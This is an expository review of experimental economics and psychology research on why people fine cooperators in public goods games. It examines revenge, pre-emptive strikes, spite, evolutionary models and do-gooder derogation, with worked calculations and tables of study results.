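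Comparing fixed groups with reshuffled ones gives a rough idea of how much revenge might contribute to the punishment of cooperators. In the treatments that Cinyabuguma and colleagues re-examined, fines on top contributors were a much larger share of punishment where groups stayed together. Revenge on a particular person is only practical in fixed groups, so it could account for much of the gap. But fixed groups also give people more reason to fear each other's next move, so revenge may not account for all of it. Revenge on a particular person can't easily explain the fines on top contributors in reshuffled groups, although someone fined in one group might take it out on high contributors in the next. People also fine cooperators in games that last a single round, where neither kind of revenge is possible.

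## Striking first against expected punishers

When D fines A in the first round, he has no earlier fine to avenge. He may be fining her because he expects her to fine him, since she can see that he contributed only 2 tokens to her 20. Fehr and Gächter mentioned this motive in a footnote to their 2000 paper, where they used a questionnaire from the end of the experiment to suggest five reasons why people fine high contributors. They called it "spiteful revenge" and listed it separately from blind revenge for earlier fines. The footnote doesn't say how many participants reported each reason.

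If D expects A to fine him, he might fine her first for either of two reasons. He may already be angry at the thought of her fine and retaliate in advance. Or he may want to stop her from fining him, which would be a true first strike. The term "pre-emptive retaliation" covers both motives, but they predict different behaviour. An angry D would fine A even in a single-round game, where he gains nothing by it. If he only wants to protect himself, he should fine her only when that might stop her.

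### What a first strike can prevent

In the standard game, a first strike cannot prevent a fine in the same round, because players choose their fines at the same time. Suppose D is sure that A will assign him three points, which will cost him 9 tokens. He has 37.2 tokens before fines, so he will end up with 28.2 if he does nothing. If he assigns three points to A, he will end up with 25.2.

A strike could still protect D later if it left A unable to pay for fines. This is hard when everyone receives new tokens every round, but one experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues had a rule that makes it possible in principle. After every third round, members got an extra chance to fine each other, but they could spend no more on it than they had earned in those three rounds, net of ordinary fines. Taking a dollar from someone cost 25 cents.

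Suppose A has earned 24 dollars over the three rounds and plans to spend 2 of them on taking 8 from D. If D takes all 24 first, he pays 6 dollars and saves 8. If he takes only 20, he pays 5 dollars and saves nothing, because A still has enough left to fine him. Even taking all 24 works only if nobody else objects, and others probably would. Before the extra stage, everyone could see how much each member had taken from above-average contributors.

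D might instead hope to deter A from fining him in later rounds. Under the usual impact ratio, assigning her three points costs him 3 tokens, and each point she then withholds saves him 3, so he recovers his cost if she assigns him one fewer point over the rest of the game. This is plausible, since punishers in the experiment by Denant-Boemont and colleagues fined less after retaliation when they could see who was retaliating.

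But in the standard game, A doesn't know who fined her, so she has no particular reason to spare D. She may also respond by contributing less, as top contributors did in the Brown experiments. At the rate seen there, each dollar D took from her would cost him about 22 cents in the next round (0.4 × 0.54 dollars), on top of the 25 cents he paid to impose the fine.

Striking first makes the most sense when D can act before A and stop her from punishing him. If he could spend 1 token in time to cancel her three points, he would save 9. The standard public goods game doesn't allow this, but other experimenters have designed games around it.

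### Games in which the first strike disarms

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) paired participants at computers and gave each 1,500 yen. Either player could press a button within a set time. The first to press paid 100 yen, while the other player lost 1,000 yen and could no longer press. If neither pressed, both kept all their money.

A player who cares only about money should press only if the other player is likely enough to press. Call the chance of that p, and assume that if both press, each is equally likely to be first. Then

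expected earnings from waiting = 1,500 − 1,000p

expected earnings from pressing = 1,400 × (1 − p) + 950p = 1,400 − 450p

The 950 is the average of 1,400 for being first and 500 for being second. Pressing is better if p is above roughly 18%. Almost half of the participants pressed, so anyone who had known this would have earned more on average by pressing too. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* that the game has two equilibria, one in which both players attack and one in which neither does. If both players fear an attack, that fear can therefore lead both to attack, which makes it correct.

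Simunovic and colleagues also ran a version in which only one player could press, to test whether people pressed from fear or from spite. Only 1 of 26 pressed. Each of the others could have paid 100 yen to end up 900 yen ahead of their partner, so a wish to come out ahead probably explains few of the attacks in the main version.

Two later experiments used smaller stakes. Mifune and colleagues gave participants five minutes to think before the game. In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), participants first learned whether their partner shared their taste in paintings, but this did not affect how often they attacked. The table applies the calculation above to each game.

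| Version | Starting money (yen) | Loss if struck (yen) | Pressing pays if chance of attack exceeds | Share who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, both can press | 1,500 | 1,000 | 18% | Almost half |
| 2013, only one can press | 1,500 | 1,000 | Never pays | 1 of 26 |
| 2016, one person against one | 500 | 400 | 40% | About 40% |
| 2017 | 1,000 | 500 | 33% | 19% |

People attacked in every version where the other side could attack, but the attack rate does not simply follow the threshold. In the 2017 study, attacks were too rare to make pressing worthwhile, so anyone who pressed to protect their money was overestimating the danger. Thirty percent of men pressed, compared with 5% of women. In a version of the 2013 study that sorted participants into groups, about 30% attacked. The sorting, rather than the stakes, may therefore explain some of the difference between the 2013 and 2017 results.

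The results also didn't fit the fear explanation when groups of three played. Groups facing one person attacked about twice as often as anyone else, while individuals attacked a group about as often as they attacked another individual. Mifune and colleagues had expected people to attack more often when they faced a group, because people tend to see groups as more aggressive than individuals. They suggest that the groups facing one person had more to lose in total, or wrongly expected a frightened individual to attack them. Both explanations preserve the role of fear, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result.

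The one-sided version is good evidence that people attack because the other side can attack. It is weaker evidence that they do so to protect themselves, because disabling the partner's button also removes an expected attack they might be angry about. Some people may also think it shameful to attack someone who can't respond. A version in which both strikes took effect, whoever pressed first, would better test whether people retaliate in advance for an attack they expect. It would also be closer to the public goods game, where one player's fine doesn't cancel another's.

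Fear can also lead to attacks when players meet repeatedly. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) introduced a game in which two players build up earnings over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other in any round. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can no longer deactivate the attacker. Across four treatments, Abbink and de Haan found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, though mutual trust could considerably reduce hostility. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that fear led up to 80% of participants in that experiment to strike.

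Abbink, Dong and Huang then made strikes less certain to work. In their version, players could buy "rockets", and only the player with more rockets could strike safely. A strike between equals disabled both players, and a strike by the weaker player disabled only the striker. Some pairs ended in a strike in each of the four treatments.

| Treatment | Pairs with a strike |
|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
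| Rockets are hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Same head start, but the players can also trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

Players who could see each other's rockets struck only when they were ahead and so knew it would work, while those who couldn't see them rarely took the risk. If people are similarly cautious in public goods games, few fines on cooperators should be first strikes, because D can never be sure that fining A will protect him. Players also struck much less often when they could agree each round on how to split 7 dollars, which was more than the two of them would earn without a deal. D likewise benefits every round from A's contributions, which gives him another reason not to strike first.

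Three of the 13 strikes in the first treatment were not defensive, because they came in the final round, when there was nothing left to protect. Abbink and colleagues note that these strikes may have been spiteful, although none of the three strikers said in the survey afterwards that they enjoyed hurting the other player.

### How much of this happens in public goods games

There is little direct evidence that people fine cooperators for fear of being fined themselves. The experiments discussed so far show that people attack others who threaten them, but those games were designed to make attacking first effective. Data from ordinary public goods games show who fined whom but usually not what the punisher expected. Asking participants beforehand what they expect would help.

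People anticipate fines. Cinyabuguma and colleagues point out that contributions are higher in games with fines from the first round, before anyone has imposed one. But this also shows that people usually respond to the threat by contributing more, which often protects them better than striking first. Raising his contribution from 2 tokens to 12 would cost D 6 tokens, since he gets back 0.4 of each one, and it might spare him B's fine of 12. D has already passed up this option by the time he can fine anyone.

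Single-round games rule out both revenge for earlier fines and first strikes meant to prevent later ones. Gächter and Herrmann ran such games in Russian and Swiss cities and reported in 2009 that people still fined cooperators, far more so in Russia. Retaliation in advance for expected fines could explain this, but so could spite or resentment of generous people.

Games in which participants never meet the same person twice lead to a similar conclusion. In Fehr and Gächter's version, top contributors received 12.5% of punishment points, compared with 8.5% when people had a small chance of meeting again. Cinyabuguma and colleagues note that the share should be lower when people never meet again if they understand the rules and punish top contributors only to retaliate. They also cite an experiment by Anderson and Putterman in which the share was 23%, though its groups had only three members,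 so top contributors made up more of each group.

### Sorting the fines by cause

Cinyabuguma and colleagues tried to estimate how often each motive led to fines on top contributors in the two Brown treatments. They attributed a fine to revenge or dissuasion if the punisher had been fined in the previous round, and to spite if the punisher fined a below-average contributor at the same time. A fine could meet both conditions or neither.

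| Condition met | 10 rounds: money | 10 rounds: fines | 20 rounds: money | 20 rounds: fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge or dissuasion | 73% | 52% | 70% | 57% |
| Spite | 53% | 48% | 37% | 52% |
| Both | 39% | 41% | 28% | 35% |
| Neither | 13% | 41% | 21% | 26% |

("Money" is the share of all the money taken from top contributors, and "fines" is the share of separate fines.)

They conclude that revenge or dissuasion can explain a substantial majority of the money taken from top contributors. The number of fines is weaker evidence for this. In the ten-round treatment, members fined 14.5% of the people they could have fined. If those fines had been spread evenly, each member would have received at least one in about 37% of rounds, so many fines on top contributors would have met the condition by coincidence. Even more would have done so if low contributors, who receive more fines, also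 impose more of the fines on top contributors.

The classification also can't isolate fear as a motive. Someone fined in the previous round may be avenging that fine or trying to avoid another. People who hadn't been fined the round before took 27% and 30% of the money in the two treatments, and some of them may have acted because they expected a fine. But Cinyabuguma and colleagues suggest other causes for these cases, mainly spite when the punisher also fined a low contributor, and confusion, resentment or amusement when they didn't.

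The last round is a better test of deterrence, because there are no later fines to deter. Participants in the 20-round treatment punished top contributors less in the last round than before, but those in the ten-round treatment did not do so significantly. Some of the fines in the 20-round treatment may therefore have been strategic. Deterrence cannot explain the fines in the last round, but payback in advance might explain some of them.

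### When punishers can be punished

In the experiment with the extra fining stage, people could be fined for how they had fined others. Groups stayed together for 18 rounds. After every third round, members saw how much each person had fined below-average, average and above-average contributors, but not what anyone had contributed, and could then fine each other.

This made fining cooperators riskier, and people did less of it. But it also gave free riders a list of who had fined low contributors, which they lack in the standard game. *Can second-order punishment deter perverse punishment?* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2006) reports that the new stage brought its own "perverse" punishment, which reduced efficiency. Overall, contributions and efficiency were slightly but not significantly higher than without the extra stage.

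Cinyabuguma and colleagues (2004) describe this as retaliation moving from one level of the experiment to another. That is probably right for many of the fines, since a free rider could now retaliate against people who punished free riders. But those people were also the most likely to fine him over the next three rounds, so he had as much reason to deter them as to take revenge.

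## Spite: paying to come out ahead of others

When D spends three points on A, he loses 3 tokens and she loses 9, so his lead over her grows from 18 tokens to 24. He may want only this larger lead. Whether it is worth 3 tokens to him depends on how spiteful he is and whom he compares himself with.

### When a spiteful player should buy a fine

Suppose D likes money and dislikes other people having it. In a group of n players, he values an outcome at

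value = own payoff − s × (mean payoff of the n − 1 others)

Here s measures how spiteful he is, and someone who ignores other people's payoffs has an s of zero. With an impact ratio of k, each token D spends on a fine lowers the others' mean payoff by k/(n − 1), which is worth s × k/(n − 1) to him. He should buy the fine only if

s × k/(n − 1) > 1.

In the 16-city game, k is 3 and n is 4, so D needs an s above 1, which is a lot of spite. A player with an s of exactly 1 cares only about his lead over the others' average, so he wouldn't mind losing a token if everyone else lost one too. A player with an s above 1 would be pleased if everyone, including himself, lost a token.

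The worked example shows why the requirement is so high. Before fining A, D leads the average of the other three by 13.3 tokens. The fine costs him 3 tokens and lowers their average by 3, so he still leads by 13.3. He gains 6 tokens relative to A but loses 3 relative to each of B and C. Thöni (2013), in *Inequality aversion and antisocial punishment*, points out that no fine in this game changes the punisher's lead over the average of the others. If players give every comparison equal weight, a wish to be ahead of the others therefore can't explain the fines.

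If D compares himself only with A, he needs an s of just over 1/3. The table gives the required s for several games discussed below.

| Impact ratio | Number of people he compares himself with | Fine worth buying if s exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 3.33 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Economists often describe concern about other people's payoffs with a function that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. If xᵢ is player i's payoff, the player's satisfaction is

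uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ/(n − 1)] × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n − 1)] × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

with both sums running over the other players j. The first sum adds up how far i is behind those who earned more, and α measures how much that hurts. The second adds up how far i is ahead of those who earned less, and β measures how much that hurts. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is never negative, which makes this a model of inequality aversion (a rival explanation for some fines on cooperators). Spite is the same function with a negative β. Subtracting a negative number adds to satisfaction, so the player enjoys every token of his lead.

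The two formulas are closely related. If β = −α, a token of difference matters equally whether the player is ahead or behind, and the function becomes

uᵢ = (1 + α) × own payoff − α × (mean payoff of the others).

Dividing by 1 + α gives the first formula, with s = α/(1 + α), which is always below 1. Such a player should therefore never buy a fine in the 16-city game, however much he cares about his position, as Thöni also notes. A player who does buy one must either be comparing himself with particular people or enjoy the harm itself enough to accept falling further behind everyone else.

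### Why spite doesn't single out the most generous

The condition for buying a fine doesn't depend on how much the target contributed. Taking 9 tokens from A lowers the others' average as much as taking 9 from C, so a spiteful D has no reason to prefer A. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) make the same point in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* and use it to argue that spite can't explain why cooperators fine mostly free riders.

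If players care about their rank, A is the worst person to fine, because she is already the poorest. C is second with 29.2 tokens and could overtake D by spending five points on him. That would leave C with 24.2 and D with 22.2. D, who wants to stay first, has more reason to worry about C than about A. Competition for rank should therefore lead to fines on rich members, who are usually free riders.

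Spite can still produce plenty of antisocial punishment, because spiteful players should mostly be the lowest contributors. Contributing makes the rest of the group richer at the contributor's expense, so someone who wants others to earn less has even less reason to contribute than a selfish person. Everyone the lowest contributor can fine has given as much or more, so even if D chose his targets at random, all his fines would count as antisocial.

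Some groups seem to fine others in this way. Sylwester and colleagues describe an experiment by Ellingsen and others in which Romanian students often punished both cooperators and free riders, while American students mostly punished free riders.

The people who fine cooperators are also mostly people who already rank first in earnings. Thöni re-analysed an experiment that Fehr and Gächter published in 2002, in which nobody met the same person twice. The members who had earned the most before fines took an average of 1.60 tokens from each member who had earned the same or less, while everyone else took 0.43. The top earners accounted for 78% of all the money that antisocial punishment destroyed. They also took more on average than everyone else in 14 of the 16 cities. Someone who is already first can only be widening their lead, protecting it, or enjoying the damage. Thöni adds that rich members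 can afford that pleasure without falling behind.

### Fines that cannot widen the gap

Researchers can use the impact ratio to test for spite. When a fine costs the punisher as much as the target, it can't change the gap between them, so someone who only wants a bigger lead over the target should stop buying fines.

Falk and colleagues tried this with 213 students in Zurich, in groups of three that played a single round. Each player either cooperated or defected. If all three cooperated, each earned 36 tokens, and if all defected, each earned 20. A lone defector earned 44 while the two cooperators earned 24 each. A lone cooperator earned 12 while the two defectors earned 32 each. Players could then use fines to reduce the payoff of either or both of the others by up to 25 tokens. Before learning what the other two had chosen, they decided how much to fine for every possible combination of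 choices.

In one version, each token a player spent on a fine took 3.33 tokens from a cooperator or 2.5 from a defector. Falk and colleagues made cooperators cheaper to fine to test some theories of fairness. In the other version, each token spent took one token from either. The table shows the share of players who imposed each kind of fine.

| Who fined whom | High impact | One for one |
|---|---|---|
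| Defectors fined cooperators | 34.0% | 0% |
| Defectors fined other defectors | 40.4% | 2.2% |
| Cooperators fined defectors | 68.5% | 59.6% |
| Cooperators fined other cooperators | 6.8% | 0% |

When fines could no longer widen the gap, only 1 of 46 defectors fined anyone. Cooperators continued to fine defectors, and those who did took about 8 tokens from them in both versions, although this cost roughly 2.5 times as much in the second. Falk and colleagues conclude that cooperators want to retaliate against unfairness, while defectors want to widen the gap between themselves and their targets.

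This is the best evidence that spite causes fines on cooperators, partly because it counts against the other motives. The game had only one round, so defectors had nothing to avenge. Angry retaliation for an expected fine doesn't fit the results well either. Cooperators punished defectors almost as heavily in the one-for-one version, so defectors there had nearly as much to be angry about in advance, yet almost none of them fined cooperators. Group size also matters. In these groups of three, a defector who compared himself with both of the others needed an s of only 0.6 to fine a cooperator, compared with 1 in the 16-city game.

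It is less certain that defectors punished to widen their lead over cooperators rather than simply to harm them. The one-for-one version also made harm over three times as expensive, so people who enjoy hurting cooperators might have stopped because of the price. A test with more ratios could separate the two motives, because punishment meant to widen a lead should stop abruptly at one for one, while punishment meant only to harm should decline gradually as the price rises.

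Deciding in advance may also have led to more antisocial fines. Falk and colleagues ran another high-impact version with 102 students, who chose their fines after seeing what the others had done. There, 17.4% of defectors fined cooperators, about half the earlier share. This figure is imprecise because only 23 people defected. But 50% fined other defectors, which is closer to what competition for rank would produce.

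Other experiments have found that antisocial fines survive at bad prices. Egas and Riedl (2005), in *The Economics of Altruistic Punishment and the Demise of Cooperation*, varied both the cost and the impact of fines, with participants from outside the usual student population. Sylwester and colleagues give the share of punishment acts that were antisocial in the version published in 2008:

| Cost to punisher : loss to target | Antisocial share of punishment acts |
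|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 28% |
| 1 : 1 and 3 : 3 | 22.3% and 18.5% |
| 3 : 1 | 13% |

At the worst of these prices, the punisher falls 2 tokens further behind the target for every 3 he spends, so nobody who wants to come out ahead should buy a fine. The share who buy one falls as the price gets worse, as we would expect if spite were the motive, but it stays well above zero.

These figures don't show how much antisocial punishment there was at each price. If people bought fewer fines of every kind when fines became expensive, antisocial punishment could have fallen much more than its share did. The game also had several rounds, so some of the fines may have been revenge, a motive Falk and colleagues had ruled out in their own experiment.

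Carpenter's 2007 experiment with American participants is harder to reconcile with a wish to get ahead. The price of fining another player ranged from one token to remove four of theirs to four tokens to remove one. Sylwester and colleagues report that price didn't affect how free riders fined cooperators, while free riders who fined other free riders responded to it more than anyone else. This suggests that free riders compete with one another for position and have some other reason for fining cooperators.

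In the most recent and much larger test, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026, *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*) had 2,010 people in representative British and American samples play six short games. In each game, another player either took 20 pence from someone or did nothing. The participant could then pay 10 pence to remove 30 pence from that player, or 10 pence in the one-for-one game. The games differed in who would be ahead after the theft and the fine, so each motive would produce a different pattern across the twelve decisions.

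Only four participants exactly followed the competitive pattern, which was to fine everyone whenever this improved their relative position. Two fined only when a theft had made the players equal and a fine would put them ahead. Another 136 followed an egalitarian pattern, and 873 never fined anyone. People fined players who had taken nothing, but they didn't do so noticeably less often in the one-for-one game. Claessens and colleagues conclude that competition can't be the only motive for these fines.

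Exact matches over twelve decisions are a demanding standard, and a statistical model that allowed for mistakes ranked the wish to get ahead among the more likely motives, after egalitarianism. Unlike cooperators in a public goods game, the players who took nothing had not given anything either, and the participant was already richer than they were in every game. Still, the results suggest that few people consistently pay for a better relative position. Some participants may have fined innocent players without a motive, because those who said they had punished people who did no harm also tended to say they had chosen at random (a correlation of 0.58).

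Sylwester and colleagues also describe a 2003 experiment by Masclet and others in which people could express disapproval but not take money from each other. Under this rule, low contributors stopped targeting high contributors. Free riders therefore seem to punish cooperators to make them lose money, whether out of spite or revenge, and not just to express disapproval.

### When rank pays

Paál and Bereczkei (2015), in *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, studied how people use fines when they are actually competing for rank. Eighty Hungarian students played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with fines available from the sixth round. First place earned 5,000 forints, second 3,000, third 2,000 and fourth 1,000, regardless of the players' totals. Players could see each other's accumulated points. A fine took four points from its target for each point the punisher spent, so it improved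 the punisher's position even relative to the group average.

Contributions fell over the first five rounds and didn't recover when fines became available. What players had contributed predicted neither the fines they received nor the fines they imposed. Players who were behind in earnings imposed more fines, significantly so in the last two rounds. Richer players tended to receive more, though this was significant in only one round. Paál and Bereczkei also found no sign of revenge, since the fines people received in one round didn't significantly predict the fines they imposed in the next. (They give the last of these correlations as 0.85 and call it non-significant, which is impossible with 80 people. It is probably a misprint for 0.085.)

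With only 20 groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of contributions or revenge. But when a higher rank earned players more money, poorer players did more of the fining and richer players tended to be the targets. In the standard game, antisocial fines come mostly from the richest members and target people who have earned no more than they have. Competition for rank therefore looks like a poor explanation for those fines. The Hungarian students also weren't strictly being spiteful, because they gained money by rising in rank.

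### Harm without provocation

Experiments outside the public goods game have looked for spite by removing every other reason to hurt someone. *The pleasure of being nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2009) describes a "joy-of-destruction" game in which two players each receive some money and decide at the same time how much of the other's to destroy. Neither player gains money by destroying the other's, and neither has done anything wrong. In one version, the computer also destroyed money at random, so players couldn't be sure who had caused a loss, and they destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions. When players could tell who had caused a loss, destruction soon became rare, which Abbink and Sadrieh attribute to fear of retaliation.

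This shows that many people will do harm if they can hide it, but not that they will pay to do it. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* that the players could destroy money for free, so any s above zero is enough to make destroying it worthwhile.

In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009), players had to pay to reduce the other player's money, and they played only once, so they had no retaliation to fear. Around 10% still did it when it was clear who was responsible. Significantly more did it when there was a chance that the other player would lose the money anyway. Abbink and Herrmann suggest that this chance made people feel less guilty. Punishers in the standard public goods game have a similar excuse, because fines are anonymous and D can tell himself that someone else would have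 fined A anyway.

In *Inequality-Seeking Punishment*, Houser and Xiao let people choose how unequal to make the outcome. One player divided some money, and the recipient could pay a flat dollar to deduct any amount from the divider. According to Sylwester and colleagues, two-thirds of those who punished deducted more than was needed to make the two players equal, so they ended up ahead. This suggests that the usual experiments, which fix the ratio of cost to damage, hide a wish to get ahead. But many of these recipients had reason to be angry about the division, so the harm wasn't unprovoked. And because deducting more cost nothing extra after the first dollar, the experiment can't show how much they would have paid for a lead.

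A more general problem with all these experiments is that participants had little else to do. In a joy-of-destruction game, people can only destroy money or do nothing. Some may destroy it out of curiosity or boredom, or because they assume the experimenter wants them to use the only option on the screen. The punishment stage of most public goods games has the same problem, since members can only fine someone or do nothing. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, suggest that this helps explain why people punish so much more in laboratories than they seem to elsewhere.

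Watson and colleagues tested this objection by offering a kinder alternative. Their 346 online participants first earned points in a game with a computer player. They could then spend up to 10 points to raise or lower another person's score by three times as much. The other person didn't exist, but participants thought they did. Only 8.4% lowered the score, while 66.5% raised it and 25.1% left it alone. Watson and colleagues had predicted that 10% to 40% would be spiteful.

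Even 8.4% may be too high. Of the 16 spiteful participants who answered a question about what they had done, only nine said they had lowered the score. The rest may have been confused or embarrassed. On the other hand, the experiment may have encouraged kindness, because it called the other person a "partner" and began with a game about trust. Most participants had also read made-up reports of what earlier players had done. Those who read about spite were less generous than those who read about generosity, but on average they still gave points away.

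The rate of 8.4% is close to Abbink and Herrmann's 10%, although their players had no way to be kind, so the result doesn't suggest that a lack of alternatives causes most of the costly spite. The much higher rate of 40% probably has more to do with destruction being free and easy to hide. Similarly, when Claessens and colleagues questioned the participants who had never fined anyone, 72% agreed that they hadn't wanted to pay to reduce anyone's bonus but would have done it for free, though they may have been thinking mainly of the players who stole.

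If roughly one person in ten will pay to hurt a stranger, about a third of groups of four would contain at least one such person. That could explain a fair number of fines on cooperators, but not large differences between cities unless spite varies a lot between them.

### How selection could favour spite

It is not obvious how a habit of paying to hurt others could evolve. The usual answer is that natural selection depends on relative success. Suppose that N individuals compete for places in the next generation, and some of them pay 1 unit to take k units from another member chosen at random. If m individuals do this, the average losses are

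spiteful individuals: 1 + k(m − 1)/(N − 1)

everyone else: km/(N − 1)

Spiteful individuals lose less than the others if k/(N − 1) > 1, however many spiteful individuals there already are. This is the condition from the start of the section with s = 1, so selection favors spite in the same cases where a player who cares only about his lead over everyone else's average would choose it.

The condition is hard to meet. With an impact ratio of 3, spite just breaks even in a population of four. In a population of 100, each act would have to do more than 99 times as much damage to the target as to the punisher. Spite can therefore spread in this way only where a few individuals compete almost entirely with one another. Raihani and Bshary argue that if competition is local, selection could favour punishment because it improves the punisher's relative position, even if it never changes the target's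 behaviour. But where groups compete with each other, a group that destroys its own resources is at a disadvantage.

More recently, researchers have looked for ways spite could evolve in larger populations. In *Prejudice driven spite*, Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025) modelled a game in which each player offers the other a share of some money and rejects offers that are too low, which leaves both with nothing from that offer. They call a player spiteful if he offers little and demands a lot. Some players are also prejudiced: they offer more to other prejudiced players and demand less from them, while treating everyone else worse. When the low offer was 0.1 and the high demand was 0.5, spite was rare at small adjustments but jumped suddenly at an adjustment of 0.2. Under strong selection, about half of a population of 100 became spiteful at that point.

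The jump comes at 0.2 because a prejudiced player's low offer then rises to 0.3 and a prejudiced player's high demand falls to 0.3. Spiteful players who are prejudiced then accept one another's offers and no longer lose payoffs through their own spite. But by then almost everyone in the large population is prejudiced, so most offers are accepted and the players classed as spiteful do little harm. Patra and colleagues also found no sharp rise when players were hostile to outsiders without favouring their own kind. The model may be relevant to conflicts between groups, but players in an anonymous public goods game usually can't tell who belongs to their own kind.

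None of this explains why anyone would target cooperators. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, offer a reason, using a model where people can also refuse to take part. Each player is a cooperator, who pays into a common project; a defector, who takes a share without paying; or a loner, who stays out for a fixed income. Loners earn more than players in a group of defectors but less than players in a group of cooperators. Afterwards, everyone can pay to fine anyone in their group, including the loners.

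A strategy specifies whether to be a cooperator, a defector or a loner, and whether to fine each of these three types, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. Earlier models allowed only four: the three roles without fines, and cooperators who fine defectors. In the simulated population, strategies with higher earnings spread by reproduction or imitation, and mutation occasionally introduces new ones.

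Without fines, the population cycles. Defectors exploit cooperators and replace them, loners then do better than defectors, and once most people are loners, cooperators can do better again. If only cooperators can fine, and only defectors can be fined, the cycle stops at cooperation. Rand and Nowak averaged the results over 100,000 combinations of costs and benefits. Cooperators made up 34% of the population without fines and 87% with fines restricted this way. When all 24 strategies were available, their share fell back to 34%.

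This happens because fines protect whichever strategy is already common. Suppose everyone is a loner who fines cooperators, and one cooperator appears. Every other member of the cooperator's group fines him, while each loner pays for a fine only when the cooperator is in the same group. The cooperator loses far more than the average loner, so cooperation can't spread. Defectors can keep loners out in the same way. On average, strategies that fined cooperators were about as common (40%) as those that fined defectors (41%) or loners (37%).

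Some of that 40% may be due to chance. A rule to fine cooperators doesn't affect a player's payoff when there are no cooperators to fine, so it can spread or disappear at random, and Rand and Nowak find that this drift dominates when fines are severe. Also, most of the fines on cooperators in the model come from loners, who don't exist in the standard game. When Rand and Nowak made participation compulsory, as it is in most experiments, defectors who fine cooperators were always the most common type and cooperation never did better than defection. Participants in real experiments cooperate far more than players in this version of the model.

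Rand and Nowak therefore suggest that people bring habits from situations they could have walked away from. In an online test, people chose between a public goods game and a fixed payment, then played a compulsory game. Those who had taken the fixed payment contributed less in the compulsory game. In a second experiment, where the compulsory game included fines, they also punished high contributors more. The model predicts this, but Rand and Nowak concede that evolved habits aren't the only possible explanation. People who prefer to stay out of group projects may dislike people who participate eagerly.

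## Do-gooder derogation: punishing people who make others look bad

Do-gooder derogation, unlike spite, gives D a reason to fine A rather than C. D's 2 tokens look much worse next to A's 20 than they would in a group where everyone gave 5. If this comparison bothers him, the most generous members should attract the most hostility, mainly from people who gave little.

D could mind looking bad for two reasons. The first is moral threat, where A's contribution makes him feel like a worse person or suspect that she looks down on him. This can happen when nobody else is watching, and it should fade when D has some other reason to feel good about himself. The second is partner competition. If someone is deciding whom to work with, A's 20 tokens make her the obvious choice, and D loses whatever he would have gained from being picked. This reason should matter only when someone is choosing a partner.

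### How someone else's good conduct can hurt

Monin (2007), in *Holier than me*, describes three ways in which good conduct can threaten an onlooker. In the public goods game they would look like this:

- D concludes that A is a better person than he is.
- D starts to doubt whether keeping his tokens was acceptable, perhaps because giving everything had never occurred to him.
- D imagines that A is judging him.

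Monin suspects that imagined reproach matters most. It also applies to the most cases, because D needn't agree that A did anything admirable. Monin's example is a driver who thinks fuel consumption has nothing to do with morality but still resents hybrid owners for seeming sanctimonious. D could likewise see the experiment as just a game and resent A for taking it seriously.

According to Monin, people may defend themselves against these threats by questioning the do-gooder's motives or by seeing her as good but naive or weak. If neither is plausible, they may dislike her and keep their distance. Monin cites a 1986 study of similar games in which defectors tended to see cooperators as moral but weak.

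People often admire good conduct and want to imitate it, so the theory has to explain when they resent it instead. Part of Monin's answer is that people feel more threatened by those who are similar to them. They can dismiss a saint as irrelevant more easily than another student who had the same 20 tokens and instructions. If he is right, laboratory games are a good place to look for resentment.

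### People who refuse to join in

*The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) tested whether people resent someone who refuses to do a wrong they have just done themselves. In the first of four experiments, participants made a speech against their own views. They then rated another person who had either made the speech too or refused on principle. Other participants rated the same people without having made a speech.

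The later experiments used a detective task, which *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017) describes in detail. Participants saw photographs and descriptions of three burglary suspects and had to say who was guilty. The descriptions pointed to the only Black suspect, and nearly everyone chose him. Participants then read a form supposedly filled in by someone else, who had either chosen the same man or refused to choose because the task was offensive.

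The table gives the average ratings, as reported in Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*. Higher numbers are more favourable.

| Experiment | People analysed | Raters who had gone along: obedient person | Raters who had gone along: refuser | Onlookers: obedient person | Onlookers: refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 60 | 0.59 | −0.50 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Suspects | 49 | 0.50 | −0.67 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
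| Suspects, men only | 117 | 1.63 | 0.53 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

(Replication Index prints the −0.50 without its minus sign, but the effect size it reports only makes sense with one.)

The refuser behaved identically whoever was rating him, and the experimenters decided at random which raters had just gone along with the task themselves. In the third experiment, the raters' belief that the refuser would reject them statistically explained their dislike of him. Monin adds that the difference between participants and onlookers was largest among people who said that being moral was important to them. If that carries over to the public goods game, a D who fines A out of resentment probably cares about being a decent group member, since a D who felt no shame about his 2 tokens would have little to resent.

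The fourth experiment tried to remove the resentment. Before seeing the other person's form, some participants spent eight minutes writing about a time they had shown a quality they valued in themselves. The others wrote about what they had eaten lately. The food group rated the refuser almost one standard deviation below an obedient person. Participants who had written about their good qualities rated him 1.3 standard deviations higher than the food group did.

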